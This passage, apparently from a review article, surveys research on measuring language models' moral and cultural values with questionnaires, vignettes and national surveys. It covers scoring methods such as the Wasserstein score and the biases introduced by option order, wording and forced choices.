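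One study gave a 20-item short form to students in 27 countries in 2012. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the data contain fewer distinct dimensions than the model assumes. The researchers revised the model to suit those nine countries, and it then ran without such errors in six of the next nine but only two of the last nine. Even in those six, requiring equal intercepts, the condition for comparing averages, reduced the model's fit from 0.87 to 0.62 on an index where 0.95 is adequate. The samples were fairly small, and the researchers accept that the longer version might have done better.

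*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports a more favourable result from the short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies. The five foundations appeared in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and other societies, but the items loaded differently on them in the two groups. People may therefore share the same five concerns even if a given loyalty score doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, as it must for averages to be comparable.

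Five factors do not always fit well, even within a single country. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, did not find them in a Dutch translation that 1,496 students completed. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used samples totalling 11,496 people and got a good fit only with seven foundations. In their model, purity and sanctity are separate foundations, as are loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country.

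The Norwegian norms illustrate the opposite problem, foundations that are hard to tell apart. Random error in people's answers weakens the correlation between two scores, and a standard correction for this is

corrected r = r / √(α₁α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the two scales' values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a scale go together. Loyalty and authority correlate at 0.67 in Norway, and their alphas are 0.71 and 0.68, so the corrected correlation is 0.67 / √(0.71 × 0.68) ≈ 0.96. Care and fairness come out at 0.97. Alpha can understate reliability, in which case the correction overshoots. Even so, the Norwegian answers look more like two broad concerns, for individuals and for the group, than like five.

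Aksoy (2024) reports in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* that the MFQ-2 has better reliability and validity than the original MFQ, and that Atari and colleagues demonstrated its measurement invariance across diverse populations. It is therefore the better choice for comparing a model with people in several countries, although it has a shorter history of use and fewer national norms.

### Early studies of models

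Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the scores were related to behaviour. They looked for prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on one foundation at a time, then asked the model how much it would donate to a children's charity. The average donation was $145 with the loyalty prompt ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country"), $88 with the care prompt and $93 with no prompt.

So a prompt that changes questionnaire scores can also change other behaviour. The foundations may not have caused the change, because a sentence about sacrifice may directly encourage giving. The results from the political prompts also fit badly with the foundations being the cause. DaVinci2 offered only $24 when the prompt described it as conservative, although conservatives usually score higher on loyalty. The same prompt made its questionnaire scores less like those of real conservatives than they were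 with no prompt, perhaps because the model had learned a caricature of conservatives.

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, 100 times in each of eight languages. GPT-3.5's loyalty score was 4.40 in Russian, 4.28 in French and 2.46 in Spanish. Scores varied far less between repeated runs in the same language. Llama 3.1's equality score ranged from 1.33 in Arabic to 3.29 in Japanese.

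Aksoy interprets such variation partly as adaptation to each language's culture. But some of it probably comes from the translated prompts or uneven training data, since French and Spanish speakers are unlikely to differ on loyalty by nearly half the length of the scale. Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. The two GPT models were closest to people overall, but no model matched them on every foundation. All of these models are now old, but the results still matter for method because a model tested only in English may have a quite different profile in another language.

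### Models and Americans on the same vignettes

The most detailed recent comparison replaces the questionnaire with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each vignette describes, in one sentence, someone violating a single foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority vignette, a girl defies her father by taking the car after her curfew. The set also covers liberty, which some versions of the theory add as a sixth foundation, and breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace a rotary phone.

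Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For most models, the rating of a vignette was the average of ten separate queries. For each developer and foundation, Kirgis then calculated

Δ = average of (s − h)

over the vignettes, where s is the models' rating and h is the average rating in Clifford's American sample. A positive Δ means that the models judge such violations more harshly than Americans did.

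The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Most models rated breaches of convention at about 0, but Meta's and xAI's models rated them at least as severely as people did.

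Kirgis also reduced the foundation scores to the two dimensions on which the models differed most. The main dimension mostly reflected loyalty, and the other contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. Models from the same developer tended to cluster together. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average, as were smaller and earlier models generally. For almost every developer, more capable models were further from the human average, with lower scores for loyalty and authority and higher scores for care, fairness and liberty.

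Takemoto found the reverse for the Moral Machine, where larger models were closer to people. Abdulhai and colleagues found mixed results. DaVinci2 was closer to people than smaller GPT-3 models were. DaVinci3, which OpenAI had probably trained further on human feedback, was farther from the moderate and conservative web volunteers than DaVinci2 was, but closer to all three Korean groups. Post-training could explain the movement away from people that Kirgis found, since a developer's most capable models also tend to have had the most post-training. Kirgis considers this plausible but could not test it, because the study did not compare models before and after post-training.

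The human data need as much caution as the model data. They come from one sample of Americans, whose answers are AI-free but about ten years older than the models, so some of the gap could reflect change among Americans since then. The average also hides disagreement. American liberals differ from the national average in the same direction as the models, so a model could show all of these gaps and still judge much as millions of Americans do.

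Kirgis raises another possible explanation for the loyalty result. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year may be telling the truth. A model that rates him leniently may weight honesty more heavily than most people do, without weighting loyalty less.

*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) also used vignettes to test six model platforms and found mostly stable profiles within and across models. If this holds up, models from different developers have variations of the same profile.

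### Looking for the foundations inside models

A model might give humanlike answers just by imitating text about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined what happens inside 14 open models. At each layer, a model represents a text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues fed each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation. They subtracted the average vector for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios and used the result as the model's care direction. They did the same for the other foundations.

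They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, posts with a given label tended to lie further along the matching direction than comparison posts. Models therefore learn to tell these kinds of moral language apart just by predicting text. Post-training changes these distinctions differently in different models. It made care much more distinct in one small Llama model, but made all five foundations less distinct in a small Qwen model.

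The separation is modest for some combinations of model and foundation. For the weakest, the paper reports only that a labelled post has a better than 55% chance of lying further along the direction than a comparison post, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yu and colleagues also changed the internal vectors while the models answered the MFQ-2:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's vector at one layer, v is the direction for a foundation, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the care direction raised the care score, and subtracting it lowered the score. The response was nearly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The interventions also shifted answers to a separate values questionnaire and to a question about political ideology. The binding foundations were associated with conservatism, as they are in people.

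The scores depend on internal features that also respond to ordinary moral language, so the model's answers are not merely stock replies to familiar items. The scores alone could not establish this. The finding does not show how much weight a model normally gives to care when it advises someone, because the researchers produced the shifts themselves.

Yu and colleagues also see support for the theory that morality has several foundations, which seems too strong a conclusion. They built the directions from scenarios that people had already sorted by foundation, and a model can presumably separate posts about tennis from posts about football just as well.

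The results also depend a good deal on the method. Andersen and Dichas tried a simpler version that took each direction from a single pair of sentences and always changed the same layer. When they pushed Google's Gemma 4 toward loyalty, its loyalty total rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Two Qwen models lost nearly all differences between the foundations.

### From a score to a profile

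Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 1,000 times. They chose this newer version because the model's training text probably included the older version's items but not the new ones. The variance of the model's scores was 43 to 121 times smaller, depending on the foundation, than that of scores from people in 19 populations. The pattern of correlations between foundations also differed from the human pattern.

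These results are a strong objection to using a model as a substitute for a sample of people, but a weaker objection to describing the model itself. As Abdurahman and colleagues point out, repeating a prompt is like questioning one participant repeatedly, and one person's answers would also vary far less than a thousand people's. The correlations have the same problem because they come from small fluctuations in a single respondent's answers.

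A fairer test treats each model as one respondent. When Kirgis did this with the vignettes, models that rated loyalty violations as severe tended to rate authority and sanctity violations as severe too, as the theory predicts. But care ratings correlated with authority and sanctity ratings, and not strongly with fairness ratings. Kirgis suspects this is because developers try to prevent toxic output. If so, a high care score partly measures something different in a model than in a person.

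A model may also score near the human average even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the attention check, and one of those three gave much the same answer to most items. All three had profiles close to the Norwegian average, so without the check they would have seemed the most similar to humans.

For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured the distance from the Norwegian average as

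d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the model's five scores, μ holds the Norwegian averages, and Σ records how Norwegians' scores vary and go together. A deviation counts for less if Norwegians themselves often deviate in that way. The average d² of the Norwegians from their own mean is necessarily about 5, the number of foundations. Gemma 4 had a d² of 3.65 and Qwen3-14B 6.26, so neither would stand out as an individual Norwegian. Gemma's care and fairness totals were each about 6 points above average, but plenty of Norwegians also score high on both.

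A prompt of a sentence or two can easily change these profiles. One that described the model as an ordinary Norwegian with moderate moral views, without mentioning any scores, reduced d² to 2.05 for Gemma and 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. The questionnaire therefore measures the character that a model adopts by default.

The strongest evidence against the inference comes from *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), which compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers with their ratings of vignettes. Each model was reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the values it endorsed in the abstract did not match its judgments of concrete cases.

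A model with a high care score might therefore still fail to judge a cruel act harshly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, likewise warns that the results do not necessarily mean that a model has stable moral beliefs or is fit to make ethical decisions.

### The case for a standard instrument

Researchers can accept much of this criticism and still defend using the questionnaire to compare models. If two models answer the same items in the same format, a difference in their scores is a difference between the models, whether or not either has anything like moral foundations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses the MFQ-2 this way, on three sizes of a model before and after fine-tuning on trivia data that made them misaligned. On the paper's scale, the average care score changed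 by 0.58 and the average purity score by only 0.13. Comparisons like this one, between versions of a model, don't require human norms.

The defence assumes that the format affects all models alike. Andersen and Dichas tested this by reversing the answer scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance instead of the weakest. This roughly halved the distances, with Gemma's d² falling from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42, but Gemma was closer to the Norwegians both times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing the attention check with the normal scale and about a 30% chance with the reversed one, probably because it was responding to the position of the digits and not to the meaning of the labels. With the normal scale alone, its profile would have looked as trustworthy as those of the other two models.

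## Comparisons of models with national populations

National surveys record how many people chose each answer to each question, while questionnaire norms summarize a reference group in a few averages. Since 2023, researchers have used survey data to find which countries and social groups a model's answers most resemble. Their studies use different surveys and models but follow similar steps.

### How researchers run a comparison

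Comparing a model with a national population starts with choosing questions that the model can sensibly answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) kept 144 of the 259 questions in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. It left out questions with a factual answer, questions about the respondent's own life, and questions that presuppose a nationality, such as how risky it is to take a bribe "in this country".

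The researchers then write a prompt, which at its simplest contains only the survey question and its options. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, also told the model that it was "an average human being", while Liu and colleagues asked it to answer from its understanding of "how humans may respond". These prompts set different tasks, so a model could call divorce justifiable when asked for its own answer and still correctly predict that many people would not.

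The next step is to obtain a distribution, which is the share of answers that goes to each option. For a country, this is the percentage of respondents who chose it. For a model, there are three common methods. If the developer discloses the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), researchers can take those for "A", "B" and so on and rescale them to add up to 1. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,000 answers per question. Liu and colleagues instead had the model write out the percentages, because earlier research had found that this method reproduced human distributions best. But these percentages are a forecast of what people say, and may not match how often the model would choose each option itself.

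Finally, the researchers measure how far the model's distribution is from the population's. A common measure is the normalized Wasserstein score, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced for this purpose:

A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as 1, and moving a tenth of the answers by one option counts as 0.1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical. Researchers usually average the score over all questions.

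Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4, and a model's figures are 0%, 10%, 40% and 50%. The easiest way to find W is to compare running totals. Up to options 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 10%, 30% and 60% for people and 0%, 10% and 50% for the model. The differences add up to W = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4/3 ≈ 0.867. The table adds three other models.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean | Score |
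|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 3.0 | |
| Model in the example | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 3.4 | 0.867 |
| Always picks option 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.733 |
| No preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.833 |
| Always picks option 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.333 |

The model that always picks option 3 matches the human mean exactly but has no spread, so it scores lower than the model in the example, whose mean is off by 0.4. It also scores lower than a model with no preference. A score of 0.83 may therefore sound impressive but mean very little. Even the worst possible model gets 0.333 on this item.

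Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". Durmus and colleagues used a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order, so their scores are on a different scale.

### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were.

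Post-training changed which groups the OpenAI models resembled. The pretrained model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with people earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708, which reversed the order, but the larger change was the drop in both scores. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, much like the model in the table that always picks option 3. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the range of views within either group.

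Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, their collection of Pew and World Values Survey questions. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Atari and colleagues compared an OpenAI GPT model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations gave average answers less similar to the model's, with a correlation of −0.70 between distance and similarity. This suggests that the model's answers were typical of WEIRD societies.

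When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers in the same data to the main dimensions on which they varied, the model was an outlier among the nations on the third and fourth dimensions. Some nation would be closest to the model even if the model were far from all of them, so the United States being closest does not show that an American sample could have produced the model's answers.

Tao and colleagues used only the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, so their results share the map's problems of measurement across countries. They placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories, averaging over ten prompt wordings for all but GPT-3. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Finland and Jordan must therefore be between 3.9 and 4.3 units apart, so GPT-4o was about as far from Jordan as Finland is. All five models leaned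 toward self-expression values but differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values.

If the models had followed the instruction to answer as an average human being literally, they should have landed near the middle of the map. GPT-4o landed near the Nordic countries, so either it did not follow the instruction or it gave answers typical of those countries as the average person's.

### Closeness compared with the human average

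Liu and colleagues compared eight models with 66 countries and territories. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.786 with Egypt and 0.788 with Myanmar. Its score with China was 0.817 when the questions were in English.

Some countries are easier to match than others, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human distribution against each country. DeepSeek-R1 scored high on similarity to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average was closer to all three. Answers in these countries are apparently near the middle of world opinion, so any middling set of answers would resemble them. Compared with the human average, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States, closer to some developed countries, and further from most other countries, especially Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

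Chile's raw score of 0.895 is not evidence that the model favours Chilean opinion, even though it is almost as high as the American score.

The human average is a demanding standard, however, because a country's Wasserstein distance from an average of many countries can never exceed its average distance from those countries, and is usually smaller. A model can therefore fall short of the human average and still be closer to Egypt than most countries are. Liu and colleagues found that the six countries closest to DeepSeek-R1 generally had low scores with the six furthest from it. Much of what separates the model from Egypt thus also separates Americans and Chileans from Egyptians.

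### Which wave models resemble

If models mostly reflect recent opinion, the gap between a model and an old survey will be partly due to the survey's age. Liu and colleagues tested this with 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three waves, which cover 2005 to 2022. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest wave, and their scores also varied least across countries in that wave. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who rate answers during post-training hold present-day views, and because the spread of mobile internet and social media has left more text from recent years.

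The result is weaker than it looks because of how they chose the countries. They included only those for which the model's wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the human average's score. Since models fall short of that average in most countries, this rule favours countries where the model happened to do well in wave 7. We should then expect lower scores in earlier waves even if the model does not lean toward recent opinion. The prompt may also have contributed, because a model asked how humans may respond will probably give answers typical of people today.

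The finding also doesn't show how models compare with public opinion since ChatGPT's release, because nearly all the wave 7 interviews took place before then. Models could be even closer to people's answers in 2026, or further away.

### Differences within countries

National averages hide large differences between people in the same country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, therefore compares ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. The data come from the survey's eleventh round, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024, so they cannot be assumed free of AI influence. Wightman and colleagues chose this survey over the World Values Survey partly because models are likely to have seen the latter in training.

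They put each question to each model 20 times and took the most frequent answer. The score for one person on one question was

A = 1 − |a − m| / R

where a is the person's answer, m is the model's and R is the number of options. They averaged this over the questions that every model had answered, which excluded eight, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions.

The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the group furthest below average. Women scored 0.010 higher than men. The widest gap was between countries, with Sweden scoring 0.090 higher than Bulgaria.

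Santurkar and colleagues had found that OpenAI's post-trained models similarly leaned toward the views of educated and wealthy Americans. The pattern recurs in Europe with newer models from four developers, which makes it one of the better-supported findings in this field. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and gay rights account for some of the religious differences, because most models either declined to answer them or supported equal rights.

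Sweden and Bulgaria differ in wealth and education, and demographic differences like these might fully explain the gap between countries. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The countries remained almost as far apart as before. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

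They also measured how much of the variation between individuals a person's country and 15 social and demographic traits could explain. For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22%, at least as much as the 15 traits together. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%. On the 21 questions about basic personal values, however, country explained much less for most models, and often less than the traits did. A study will therefore tend to find national differences if it asks about immigration and trust in parliament, but the differences may be mainly social if it asks how much people value adventure or tradition.

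The models' overall scores, which ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, are harder to interpret. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 followed by Mistral Large, both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. If people were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75 and one that always answered 0 would score 0.55, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme or moderate answers did not explain the main group differences, though it could account for part of them, especially with these two models.

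Scores of this kind also favour groups whose members agree. If everyone in a group picks option 3, a model that picks option 3 scores 1. With the divided population in the earlier table, the same answer scores 0.8, although no other single answer would score higher. Some of the gap between two groups' scores may therefore come from how much the members of each group agree rather than from which answers they choose.

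### Asking a model to answer as a country

Durmus and colleagues also asked their model how someone from a particular country would respond, and its answers became most similar to those of the country named. But the shift was sometimes too large. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how Russians would respond, so naming the country increased its error from about 30 percentage points to about 43.

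Tao and colleagues found the same mixture of gains and losses. When GPT-4o was told that it was an average person born and living in a given country, its average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the match did not improve for 29% of countries and territories, and the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, presumably because the prompt replaced default answers that were already close to those of Finns with a less accurate imitation.

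Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the form of the request matters. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt gave only the translated question. Another added that the user came from the country, a third told the model to answer as a person from there, and a fourth asked it to predict such a person's answer. For each, they calculated

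improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the human distribution, B is the model's answer to the plain English question, R is its answer to the new prompt, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A negative result means that the prompt moved the model away from the people in question.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
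| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked about equally well. Gemini's figure was 0.075, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on democracy and trust in institutions. Gains for Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the largest of any country, which fits Tao and colleagues' finding that country prompts help most where the default answers are least accurate.

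The prompts changed the models' answers much more than they brought them closer to people's answers. Under the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.261, but their distance from people's answers fell by only 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. The remaining distance may not be mostly error, because the models gave one answer per question and a single answer cannot match a divided population. In the earlier table, even the closest single answer, option 3, is 0.267 from the human distribution.

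The studies disagree about whether prompting a model in a population's language makes its answers more like that population's. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model more like speakers of those languages, and the language-only column above shows hardly any benefit. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models in 11 languages, found that naming a culture helped more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. But in Liu and colleagues' study, translating the prompt into Chinese raised the models' average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling them in English to answer as Chinese people had almost the same effect (0.836), and doing both gave 0.859.

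The difference in tasks may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues asked for a forecast of human answers in every condition, and a model asked in Chinese how humans may respond could reasonably assume that the humans are Chinese. A model asked for its own answer has less reason to change it with the language. This does not fully explain the result in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, where adding the local language to a named culture brought no further gain.

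### Models from different developers

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese models do not resemble Chinese people in their values. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 were similar in how closely they matched different countries, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. All ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, whatever their origin, were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. They leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

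The Economist found more variety when it placed 25 models on the World Values Survey's cultural map in June 2026. According to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, *AI Worldviews* (2026), most models were in the self-expression half of the map but far apart. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, but the later DeepSeek V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional-secular axis from R1. xAI's Grok stood alone on the traditional side.

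These results conflict less than they seem to. Tao and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's models scored similarly on self-expression and differed more on the axis from religious to secular values. The map also depends on only ten questions, so a new answer on God or abortion can move a model a long way, but would hardly change an average over 63 or 144 questions. It seems safe to say that most models lean toward self-expression values, but each version has to be checked to see whether it is religious or secular by the map's standards.

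### Why a model is close to a group

None of these comparisons can establish why a model resembles one population more than another. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But raters cannot explain the poor match in the models trained only to predict text, because no rater had influenced them, and OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

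Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate the possible causes statistically. They compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories and measured each part of "WEIRD" separately. Wealth was the strongest predictor of a country's closeness to the model, followed by being Western. Education, industry and democracy were not significant predictors after controlling for the other factors. Internet freedom, a rough proxy for how much a country's people contribute to training text, explained some of the effect of wealth, but most of it remained.

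This is useful evidence against equating "non-Western" with "poorly represented", since East Asian countries and Russia were relatively well represented. It says little about causes, because countries with a free internet differ from others in many ways that could affect both their people's values and their presence in training data. To identify a cause, researchers would have to change one part of a model's training and keep the rest the same.

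### Whether closeness is good

A high score also doesn't show that a model's values are good, since majorities can be wrong. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) measured how close five models' answers were to those of WEIRD countries on the World Values Survey, and separately checked the answers for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters.

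The Ghent results show why the two questions need separate answers. A model that supports equal rights for gay people will score lower with respondents who oppose those rights. Those respondents may be concentrated in particular religions and countries, but the model's low score with them is not in itself a fault.

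## Experiments on what a model's survey answers measure

When researchers compare a model with national populations, they treat its answers as a property of the model. They can test this assumption by questioning the same model in different ways. If the answers change when the options appear in a different order, part of the result comes from the questionnaire. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* applies two standards from psychological testing to models. A test is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

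### Option order and labels

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau demographic survey to 43 models. All of the models tended to pick the option labelled A, whatever answer it stood for, and the tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the question about sex listed its options in the usual order, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seemed to represent a mostly male population. Reversing the order could make the population look mostly female.

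To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders. Models without post-training then spread their answers almost evenly over the options on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but all of them were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

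This could explain why models seem to resemble some groups more than others. A model that splits its answers 50–50 on every yes-or-no question will be 10 points away from a group that splits 60–40 and 40 points from one that splits 90–10, whatever those groups believe. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the Pew and World Values Survey questions that earlier studies had used. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that pretrained models were closest to poorer Americans, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. On the same questions, these were the income, political and religious groups with the most evenly spread answers. The models may therefore have learned nothing in particular about the views of poorer Americans.

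The order of answer options still affected the responses of models from 2024. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions, varying the wording or options in ten ways. They repeated each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose it more than 20 times as often when it came last.

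Larger models answered more consistently. Reversing the order of the options left Gemini 1.5 Pro's distribution of answers unchanged on 69% of the questions, compared with 50% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But rephrasing a question changed even the largest models' answers, and answers were generally less stable on ten-point scales than on four-point scales.

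One study found a bias toward the label A and the other found a bias toward the last position, so researchers can't correct for order by subtracting a known bias. Averaging answers over several orders works in both cases.

### Wording and forced choices

Many value questionnaires have no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on one of them, the Political Compass Test, which asks for one of four degrees of agreement with each of 62 statements. When they showed the models the options without requiring a choice, the four OpenAI models gave only one valid answer in total. In 95% of a sample of invalid replies from all ten models, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides.

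Most earlier studies instructed the model to pick an option. This makes the test possible, but also produces positions the model would not otherwise have taken.

Small changes in wording had large effects too. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score moved further left, from −1.5 to −3.2, and it became more libertarian. The combined shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Yet the direction of a model's lean seems more robust than its size. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado that similarly found models leaning in the same political direction on different tests.

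Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice position on 19 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model did so on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing in the multiple-choice test to disagreeing in the text. This looks more like a habit of agreeing with survey statements, or of objecting to them in essays, than like 42 separate changes of view. Free-text answers were somewhat more stable under rewording. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements in free text, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice format.

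*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar problems in larger and newer models, testing GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three others. The researchers took 180 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues and changed only the direction of the scale, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 equals about one step on every third question. A study that uses a single format may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural difference.

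Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When all four answer options expressed a preference, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask the question. The forced choices could still reveal a weak preference that would matter in a decision with no neutral option, but they are poor evidence that GPT-4o firmly ranks lives by nationality.

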